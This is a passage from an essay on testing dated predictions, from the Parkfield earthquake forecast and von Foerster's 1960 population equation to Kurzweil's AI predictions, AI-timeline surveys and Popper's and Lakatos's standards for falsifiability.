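Geologists have already been through a missed date of this kind. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, numbered them from one to six and fitted a straight line to the dates:

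date = 21.7 × number + 1836.2

The line puts the seventh earthquake in early 1988. Bakun and Lindh gave a 95% margin of 5.2 years either way and expected the earthquake before 1993. The US Geological Survey (USGS) and the state of California installed instruments throughout the area to record it, but no earthquake came within that period.

The narrow window depended on an auxiliary assumption about the fifth earthquake, which happened in 1934, about a decade earlier than the fitted line predicted. Bakun and Lindh assumed that stress builds up at a constant rate and that the fault must break once the stress reaches a fixed limit. A smaller shock could set off an earthquake early, as they thought had happened in 1934, but no earthquake could come late. They therefore left 1934 out of the fit. With 1934 included, the gaps between earthquakes range from 12 to 32 years and have a standard deviation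 of about seven years. A window of two standard deviations would have lasted until about 2002.

Jackson, in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, compared the forecast with the simplest rival model, in which earthquakes strike Parkfield at random, on average once every 22 years. Under that model, the chance of at least one earthquake in ten years is 37%. Jackson held that the failure supports only weak conclusions, but Bayes' rule gives stronger ones than he suggests. If the two models start out equally likely, a successful forecast would have raised the probability of Bakun and Lindh's model to 72%, and the failure lowers it to 7%.

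USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994), a government review, also concludes that the model's assumptions were too simple for Parkfield, and that the forecast should have included the chance that those assumptions were wrong. If Bakun and Lindh had given their model a 60% chance of being right and the random model 40%, they would have announced a probability of about 72% instead of 95%. The reviewers still considered Parkfield the likeliest place in the United States to observe a moderate earthquake. Estimates at the time clustered around 10% a year, roughly twice the long-run average, so the experts in effect still expected an earthquake soon, though later than first forecast.

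The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, almost seventeen years after the central date and almost twelve years after the window closed. If the chance of an earthquake was 10% a year, the probability of waiting at least that long after 1992 was 29%. Under the random model, it was 59%. It was therefore reasonable to say "soon", although the outcome slightly favours the view that the fault had no schedule.

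Defenders of the original forecast had one reasonable excuse. A larger earthquake had struck Coalinga, about 40 kilometres away, in 1983, and Bakun and Lindh wrote in 1985 that they did not know how it would affect the timing at Parkfield. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that later studies attributed a delay of up to a few years to the Coalinga earthquake. That was too little to explain a wait until 2004. Researchers could calculate the size of the effect, so the excuse covered only a limited delay, as a 90-day rule for new AI models would.

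Harris and Arrowsmith also describe how the earthquake contradicted two related theories. If the fault breaks whenever it has regained the strain it last released, the earthquake should have come long before 2004. If the size of an earthquake depends on the time since the last one, a 38-year wait should have produced a bigger one. The earthquake fit much better with the claim that this section of the fault breaks repeatedly in moderate earthquakes, since the rupture stayed within the expected section.

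The 2004 earthquake should not count as a late success for the forecast. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) point out that it also differed in character from the predicted one. In 1934 and 1966, a magnitude 5 foreshock came seventeen minutes before the main shock, but there was no such foreshock in 2004. They also note that such an earthquake was fairly likely to occur by chance anyway, and that newer versions of the model are harder to falsify because they have more adjustable parameters.

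A Singularity in 2057, twelve years after Kurzweil's date, would support his theory over its rivals only if it had the features he derived from that theory, such as $1,000 of computing reaching 10²⁶ calculations per second shortly beforehand and people multiplying their intelligence by connecting their brains to machines. If AI had instead redesigned itself on chips that were getting cheaper at a steady rate, while human brains stayed the same, Good's argument from the 1960s would explain the event better than Kurzweil's curve.

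## The record of past predictions and how they were scored

In 1985, geologists forecast an earthquake at Parkfield and specified its magnitude and a deadline, so anyone could see in 1993 that the forecast had failed. Few predictions about intelligent machines are as easy to score. The clearest failure of a dated singularity prediction so far is one about population, whose date passed last month.

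### A population that becomes infinite

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a curve in *Science* on which world population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They collected 24 estimates of the population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted this equation to them:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

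*N* is the number of people and *t* the date in years. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the bracket shrinks towards zero and *N* grows without limit.

Von Foerster and his colleagues derived the equation by assuming that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population develops better technology and can grow by a higher percentage each year. The population *N* then grows at a rate proportional to *N*^2.01, which is almost exactly the law d*W*/d*t* = *W*², under which knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. In the equation, each doubling takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite. Starting in 1960, the first doubling takes 34 years, the next 17 and the one after that about eight.

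The curve fitted two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of 7%, and it also matched new data well for three decades. The table compares its values with actual mid-year populations.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1985 | 4.5 billion | 4.9 billion |
| 1993 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
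| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

Umpleby's list of later checks includes a 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In an October 2026 essay, summarised in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found that the curve consistently beat conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* says the population fell behind slightly earlier, around 1993.

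The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. According to IBTimes UK, the rate peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, when the curve required only 1.5%. By 1980 the curve required 2.1%, but the real rate had fallen to about 1.8%, although the total was still above the curve. The required rate reached 3% by 1994. Comparing only the totals therefore delayed detection of the failure by more than ten years. Similarly, if the doubling time in Kurzweil's price curve stopped shrinking, that would be visible long before any milestone was missed.

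In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Birchenall argues more broadly that von Foerster treated the conditions of his own time as permanent. Someone who extrapolated Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The curve also gives absurd results when extended backwards, placing the first human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. Von Foerster and his colleagues knew this and replied that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. They did not apply the same caution to the 66 years ahead, which they considered a very short extrapolation.

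### Was it a forecast at all?

As the date approached, several writers argued that von Foerster had never meant the prediction literally. 13 November was his birthday, and Cohen called the exact day a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) had already reported that he did not really expect an infinite population. Luis Rocha, a complexity scientist who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show, tongue in cheek, that people should limit population growth themselves before the planet's finite resources did.

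The historian Alan MacEachern, who examined von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reports that von Foerster defended the article in earnest against critical letters and wrote a withering reply to one before learning that the letter was a joke.

His intentions don't affect the test, because an equation can fail whatever its inventor believed. The article's wording does matter, because the subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". Census figures refuted the assumption that growth would continue in the same way, but they could not refute the conditional itself, which is a mathematical claim.

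Critics also don't need to wait until the middle of 2032, the end of the 5.5-year margin that von Foerster and his colleagues gave, to reject the date. If the equation's date moves to 2032, it still gives about 27 billion people for 2025, more than three times the actual population. The margin covered only the scatter of the old estimates around the curve. It left out the chance that the curve would stop applying, which was the mistake in the Parkfield forecast too.

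Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna on the day von Foerster had predicted. Hindustan Times reports that they debated whether warnings of catastrophe can help to prevent it. If people heed a warning and prevent the catastrophe, the prediction will look like a failure. This would excuse von Foerster's prediction only if his article had helped to lower birth rates, but the usual explanations for the decline are contraception, women's education and the move to cities.

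The failure of the 1960 equation bears on the Singularity thesis because the two rely on similar mechanisms. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes a loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed in the 1960s. Alexander suggests that AI could restore it, because companies could then turn money into researchers directly. If so, the failure shows that one weak link can end two thousand years of accelerating growth, but it gives no reason to think that every such loop must break.

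### Good's century and Vinge's window

I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody built one. The AI systems of December 2026 can prove famous conjectures but still do poor work on some office tasks, so they don't meet his definition either. His prediction was at least 26 years too early. But Good claimed only somewhat better than even odds, so the failure counts against his judgement of the date far more than against his argument for an intelligence explosion.

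In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average interrogator 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Language models have since passed that mark easily, but more than twenty years later than he expected.

Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the later limit is four years away. He gave no probability, so a miss would be hard to score. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he also predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Whether that came true depends on what counts as having the means. A defender could argue that the term refers to hardware, and that the chips of 2023 were good enough and only the programs were missing, but nobody had the means in 2023 if they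 include knowing how to write those programs.

### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil has made many more predictions than Good or Vinge, so people can calculate a success rate for him. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In early 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 89 of them entirely correct. He called another 13 "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years, and three partially correct. He judged two to be about ten years off and one to be wrong.

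Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers as independent judges. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order, so that nobody could pick the easy ones. Volunteers were asked to judge whether a statement would have been useful to someone planning for the future in 1999, rather than whether it sounded impressive in hindsight. They could count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011.

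One volunteer judged all 172 statements and the others at least ten each, which made 531 assessments, or about three per statement:

| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 58 | 11% |

Predictions were rated true or weakly true in 228 assessments, or 43%. (Adding the rounded shares gives the 42% that Armstrong and colleagues report.) The volunteer who judged every prediction supplied almost a third of the assessments, but giving all nine volunteers equal weight changes the results by only about one percentage point. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, rated 57% of the predictions false or weakly false, compared with 46% in the first group. The second group worked without randomisation or blinding, so its figure deserves less weight,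 but the eleven-point gap shows how much a score can depend on the judges.

Both groups' figures were far below Kurzweil's own. His first two categories contain 102 of the 108 predictions, or 94%. His later count was 127 out of 147, or 86%.

Part of the difference comes from how the scorers divided the text. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would mainly use portable computers much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of 1999. In the next sentence he added that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. A scorer who treats the passage as one prediction can call it essentially correct, while one who splits it gets one success and one failure. These divisions can't explain the whole gap, though, because the volunteers rejected nearly half of the separate predictions.

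Armstrong and colleagues consider the result good for ten-year forecasts, because many of the statements were specific and some failed for that reason. They are less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggests to them that he does not learn much from his errors. They advise people to trust his model of continuing exponential trends more than his personal judgement. That advice seems fair for 2009, although the part of his model in which computing gets cheaper at an ever faster rate has since failed.

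Kurzweil's success rate of 43% is hard to interpret without a comparison, and nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to judge the same 172 statements. If they would have expected most of the successes too, his theory deserves little credit for them.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, dividing them into 105 statements that 34 volunteers assessed. The results were considerably worse than for 2009. More than half of the volunteers' verdicts rated a statement plainly false. Some decline was to be expected, since these predictions looked twenty years ahead instead of ten. But if the 2009 predictions had failed mostly because they were a few years early, the same ideas should have had time to succeed by 2019.

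### "Computers will disappear"

At a TED conference in February 2005, Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." He predicted that they would be so small that they would be in people's clothing and surroundings, and that images would go straight to the retina. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, used this prediction as his main example in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010).

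Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010 was false if taken literally. He evidently meant more loosely that small devices would take over many of the desktop computer's jobs, and in 2010 smartphones and tablets were widespread. But Rennie points out that such devices were already popular when Kurzweil spoke. The BlackBerry smartphone and Handspring's Treo had been on sale since 2002, and Microsoft had introduced pocket and tablet versions of Windows by 2001. A scorer can count the prediction as correct on the looser reading, but then it told the audience nothing new.

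Rennie found the same weakness in a more famous success. In 1990 Kurzweil correctly predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases, but many others expected this too. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on the state's Minitel network to look up phone numbers and exchange messages with strangers.

Kurzweil defended his predictions most fully in his reply to an earlier critic, the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil answered that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108. He also defended some of the seven. He had predicted computer displays built into eyeglasses, and some existed. The prediction, he wrote, "did not say that all displays would be this way", or even that such displays would be common. He had also predicted that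 three-dimensional chips would be common, and he maintained that many if not most chips now were three-dimensional. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey's forecast that such chips would make up only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015.

Kurzweil also objected to Rennie's article, first of all to the word "foolproof". An editor at IEEE Spectrum had added that word by mistake after Rennie checked the text, and the magazine apologised. The correction does not affect the example of the disappearing computers.

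Kurzweil's complaint about selection is justified, since a critic can make any forecaster look bad by choosing seven failures from 108 predictions. His defence of the eyeglasses prediction is much weaker, because almost any prediction about technology will succeed if one working prototype is enough to make it true.

### What a forecaster should write down

These disputes suggest some rules for anyone who wants others to be able to score a prediction:

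- Replace words such as "common" with a number. "At least 20% of chips sold" would have settled the argument over three-dimensional chips.
- Make one claim per statement, so that a success and a failure in the same sentence cannot be merged into "essentially correct".
- Give a closing date and say in advance whether a near miss counts. Armstrong's volunteers allowed two extra years, whereas Kurzweil allowed "a few".
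- Describe how things stand on the day of the prediction. A reader can then see what would have to change.
- Publish the complete list of predictions, and let someone else choose the judges.
- Attach a probability, so that a cautious forecaster and a bold one do not get the same credit for the same success.

By these rules, Kurzweil could have said in 2005 that there was a 70% chance that more than half of American computer users would look at a display in their glasses or contact lenses instead of a screen by the end of 2010. Hardly anybody did by then, so the prediction would have plainly failed, and his audience would have learned something about his forecasts. His bet on the Turing test is much better because both sides agreed in writing on judges, procedures and a deadline, although he gave no probability.

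### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A single forecaster may be unusually good or bad, so researchers have also studied AI predictions as a group. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range and the 50% date if the forecaster gave one. This involved some guesswork. AI Impacts (2015) points out that this method can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers may have meant much the same.

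The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years or more, but many predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classified as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed, most of them made before the loss of confidence in AI in the 1980s, showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions might suffer from the same biases as the failed ones.

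The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The comparison had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on an argument or model. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups.

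Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. By then the original conclusion had also appeared in the 2014 study that scored Kurzweil's predictions.

Armstrong recalculated the figures for four groups. The "AGI" group consists of researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The last column gives median dates for predictions made since 2000, which AI Impacts calculated after editing the dataset.

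| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

Although the numbers are small, with only six futurists and six "others" in the last column, the groups differ substantially. The gap between the two kinds of AI researcher is 18 years, but it doesn't show which kind knows more. People who expect human-level AI soon have a good reason to work on it, so their optimism may be as much a cause of their choice of field as a result of it.

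The clustering is weaker but still present, since every group except "others" still favours dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This gives only limited support to the common claim that AI is always twenty years away and that forecasters simply repeat a convenient number. According to AI Impacts, forecasters before and after 2000 did expect similar waits, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so there was little time for the waits to change. And a forecast made in 2010 for twenty years ahead can't count as another failure until 2030 has passed.

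The sample also favours people who want to be heard. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that about half of the surveys gave later dates than expected, typically by about a decade. Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists also suggests this bias. Most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the dataset counts the whole survey as a single prediction. The well-known failures of early AI forecasting may therefore reflect who made public predictions more than what most researchers believed.

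Expertise does not guarantee accurate predictions. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference with the work of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticised AI research in the 1960s. Dreyfus was far more accurate, even though the Dartmouth researchers seemed the better guides to the future of their field by any reasonable measure available then.

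### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

People may also favor the popular dates because they hope to be saved from death. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds onto computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, each had predicted a date around the year they would turn seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept the data.

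Forecasters in the larger dataset did not tend to choose dates near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts tested whether older forecasters expected a much shorter wait than younger ones, as they would if everyone chose a date near the end of their life. The correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, practically zero.

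This is decent evidence against wishful thinking as the main source of predicted dates for human-level AI. It is weaker evidence about the Singularity, because AI Impacts points out that a machine as clever as a person would not by itself save anybody's life, whereas a copied mind or a Singularity might. Kurzweil's date of 2045 doesn't fit the law in its simple form, since he was born in 1948 and would be 97 by then, though he also expects medicine to extend his life. A forecaster who chose a date out of hope could still be right, so the law would be a reason to distrust the forecaster's judgement but would not test the prediction.

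### Forecasts that expected too little

The failures described so far mostly came from expecting too much too soon, but recent forecasts of AI have more often expected too little. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

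Two of Todd's examples show how large the errors were. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

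The forecasts cover only eighteen months and are closely related, because one unexpectedly strong generation of models can raise both test scores and revenue. They also concern near-term quantities that anyone can look up. Someone who underestimated a mathematics score in 2026 may still be right to doubt that human life will change beyond recognition by 2045. But Todd's results do undermine the habit of treating the later date as the safer one. Demographers in the 1960s made a similar error when their cautious projections did worse than an equation in which population eventually became infinite.

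*AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario, described month by month how AI might automate coding by early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his collaborators published it in April 2025. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that most of the qualitative ones were on track, but that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

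A score for pace is more useful than a list of hits and misses because it can be converted into a new date. At 65% of the predicted pace, a milestone that the scenario placed two years ahead takes about 3.1 years, so coding would be automated in the spring of 2028 instead of early 2027. The group's revised model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), delayed that date further, to several years later than in the model behind the scenario, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

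The group's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. One simple method it discusses extends the revenue of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, until it makes up most of the world economy. At that rate, revenue would pass half of today's gross world product in about 2031. The group admits this is somewhat silly, since every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off, but it thinks AI might be the exception because AI could in principle do every kind of work. Von Foerster had a similar reason for believing that his curve would continue.

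## Whether a theory that keeps changing its date is scientific

*AI 2027* moved its date for automated coding after grading its own predictions. Some critics take changes like this as proof that forecasts of intelligent machines can never be shown wrong, because the forecaster can always choose a later date. The charge fits some forecasters but fits Kurzweil poorly, since he has kept his main dates for decades while changing the numbers he derived them from.

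### Larson's charge

The computer scientist Erik Larson directed the charge at predictions of true AI. Goodreads' *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence Quotes* credits the passage to his 2021 book of that name. His argument runs as follows:

- Nobody can test the story that technical progress will keep accelerating. People "just have to wait around and see".
- If the predicted year passes without true AI, somebody can forecast another year a few decades later.
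- AI in this sense is therefore unfalsifiable and, by the accepted rules of scientific method, unscientific.

Waiting is an ordinary way to test a prediction. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that the comet of 1682 would return in 1758. He died in 1742, and an amateur astronomer saw the comet on Christmas Day 1758. The Singularity thesis is easier to test in one respect, because people can check its claims about computer prices every year.

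The complaint that failed dates are replaced with later ones confuses a prediction with the people who make it. "True AI by 2029" will be false if 2029 ends without true AI, and a later forecast of 2050 will be a different prediction, quite possibly from a different person. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book in The New Atlantis, observes that each generation has had its own prophets of imminent human-level AI and its own sceptics. This long run of failures is a good reason to distrust the next prophet, but it doesn't show that any one theory has changed its date. In the FARSIGHT interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth*, Larson recalls reading a book by Kurzweil early in his own career that proposed 2029 as the year when computers become as smart as people, a date Kurzweil still gives.

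Larson's conclusion does hold for a claim without a date, such as "True AI is coming", and such claims seem to be his real target. Viraj Kulkarni, reviewing the book in The Wire Science (*In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability*), reports that Larson wants to debunk the inevitability of true AI, not its possibility. Larson also writes, in a passage quoted on Goodreads, that the future intelligence of machines "is a scientific question, not a mythological one".

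People can test Larson's own theory of AI by waiting. He argues that general intelligence requires abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a plausible explanation, such as seeing wet grass and guessing that it rained overnight. Today's systems rely on induction from data, and he holds that abduction cannot be reduced to induction, so he concludes that they will never reach general intelligence. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 make this harder to believe, since a mathematician usually has to guess a promising route before checking it. Larson could reply that mathematics is still a narrow field, but a system that did every kind of intellectual work by today's methods would refute him.

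### Popper's rule against rescues

A testable theory can become untestable because of what its defenders do. Popper observed in his 1953 Cambridge lecture *Science* (Popper, 1962) that admirers of a refuted theory can always save it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory, but that doing so destroys or at least lowers its scientific status.

Popper's example was Marx's theory of history. Some early versions made testable predictions about the coming social revolution, which Popper considered refuted. For example, Marx had expected the revolution in the most industrialised countries, but it came first in largely agricultural Russia. Marx's followers then reinterpreted the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. Popper thought psychoanalysis had never been testable, because Freud or his rival Alfred Adler could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies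 trying to save one.

Kurzweil's thesis resembles early Marxism more than psychoanalysis. It includes claims about prices and dates that can fail, so whether it is scientific depends partly on how he and his supporters react when one does. The exception is the claim of a rupture in human history, which is too vague to test in the same way. Popper describes it as a soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail. *The Prophet*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book in The New Republic, calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

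Popper held that people should agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for the Turing test. Most of Kurzweil's other predictions had no such agreement, so in 2010 he and his critics could still argue about whether his prediction of eyeglass displays had come true.

Sceptics can break Popper's rule too. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said machines were at least two decades away from describing the content of an image. The next month, Google presented a program that could do this. When a journalist asked him about it, Poggio questioned whether the ability amounted to real intelligence. His question may be fair, but if sceptics take every success of AI to show that the task never required intelligence, then their claim that machines will never be intelligent cannot be falsified either.

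Rescuing a theory from a failed prediction is sometimes good science. When astronomers found that Uranus was not following the orbit Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it had to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there in 1846. Popper was fond of this example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Le Verrier later tried the same solution for Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and predicted a planet called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both assumptions protected Newton's theory from a failed prediction, but astronomers could test them by looking where the planets were supposed to be.

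### Trends, laws and future knowledge

Popper also objected to scientific prophecies about history in general, however honestly people defend them. He argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), in a passage quoted on the blog ayjay, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The second premise is plausible because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it.

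In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), Perone applies this argument to Kurzweil. He criticises only the scientific status that futurists claim for their predictions, not the predictions themselves, and concludes that the predictions "aren't scientific by any means".

That goes too far, because Popper's argument is about the content of discoveries, and many of Kurzweil's predictions are about their rate. A librarian can estimate how many papers a physics journal will publish next year without knowing any of the results, and somebody can predict the price of computing in 2030 without knowing how engineers will achieve it. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI includes both kinds of prediction. He was wrong about the content when he said that the software would come from studying the brain, but he may still be right about the date. Popper's argument is strongest when applied to the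 discoveries of superhuman minds, and there Kurzweil concedes something similar, writing that we cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity.

Popper's distinction between trends and laws is more of a problem for him. A law holds everywhere and always, while a trend describes one stretch of history and can end when the conditions behind it change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper named technical progress as one of the trends that people mistake for laws. He gave population growth as an example of a trend that could last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. World population growth changed this way in the 1960s, shortly after von Foerster had extrapolated it to infinity.

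Kurzweil calls his principle the law of accelerating returns, but the price of computing has behaved like a trend rather than a law. The time it took computing power per dollar to double shrank for decades and then stopped shrinking. A trend can still support a prediction if somebody explains it and states the conditions for it to continue. Kurzweil's explanation, that better tools help engineers build the next ones, supports a conditional prediction, such as "if companies keep investing and physics allows it, computing will keep getting cheaper", but not an unconditional date. Astronomers can give unconditional dates for eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats its movements, neither of which is true of the chip industry.

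Some of Marx's defenders say he only described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. David Gordon mentions this objection in his Mises Wire column and sets it aside. A defender of Kurzweil could make the same argument about him, but would then have to give up the claim that the Singularity is inevitable.

Popper also doubted that anyone can find a law by watching a single process. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he argues that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar will not help us to predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Kurzweil can answer that he has observed more than one process. In 2024 he reported that the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen by about 99.997% since his 2005 book, or about fifteen halvings. But most of that fall came within a few years of 2007, when a new type of sequencing machine arrived, so it was not steady exponential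 progress.

*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on LessWrong, suggests that Kurzweil cherry-picked his examples, since he doesn't mention the many technologies that have violated his law. Kurzweil limits the law to information technologies, which excludes aircraft and houses. That is reasonable if he decides what counts as an information technology before looking at how fast it improves, but if he decides afterwards, he can exclude any slow technology that would contradict the law.

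People may also act on a forecast and so affect whether it comes true. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the oracle whose prophecy helped cause the events it foretold. From the 1990s until 2016, chip companies published joint roadmaps that treated Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a target. Computing may have become cheaper so regularly in part because the industry planned for it. This does not make the forecasts less accurate, but it makes their success weaker evidence of a law that would hold without such planning.

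### Lakatos's standard and Kurzweil's changing numbers

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought Popper was too strict about rescues. Scientists rarely drop a good theory because of one failed prediction. They usually keep its core and change the assumptions around it, and Lakatos called the resulting series of theories a research programme. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to surprising new predictions and at least some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes only bring it back into line with known facts. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when his comet would return, and Lakatos counted that prediction among the successes that made Newton's programme progressive.

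Kurzweil has changed his forecast of when an ordinary computer will match one human brain several times, so it is a good case for applying this standard. In the earliest version considered here, a magazine column called *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992), he estimated the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, about 150 million times faster than a specialised computer that Ricoh was making. He expected the speed and the number of computing elements each to double every 18 months, making such machines four times as powerful. At that rate, a gain of 150 million takes between 13 and 14 of these 18-month periods, or about twenty years.

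The table compares that forecast with his later ones. The last column extends his price chart from its 2023 value, assuming a doubling every sixteen months.

| Year of forecast | Computing power of one brain | When a personal computer should match it | When $1,000 buys that much, by his chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ cps | 2012 | About 2033 |
| 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ cps | 2019 | About 2033 |
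| 2005 | 10¹⁶ cps | Around 2020 | About 2031 |
| 2012 | 10¹⁴ cps | Well before 2020 | About 2022 |

Between 1992 and 1999, Kurzweil postponed his date for a brain-sized computer by seven years, so it was still twenty years away, exactly as Larson describes. But by 2001 he had also proposed the double-exponential price formula, which was a bold new prediction of the kind Lakatos wanted, though it failed.

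In 2012 Kurzweil changed the other side of the comparison. In a self-interview about his book of that year, on How to Create Mind's *About The Author* page, he puts the brain at 10¹⁴ cps, a hundredth of the figure behind his 2005 dates. He derived it from a theory of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. In the book, he allows each of them 100 cycles per second and about 3,000 calculations per cycle:

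3 × 10⁸ recognisers × 10² cycles per second × 3 × 10³ calculations ≈ 10¹⁴ cps

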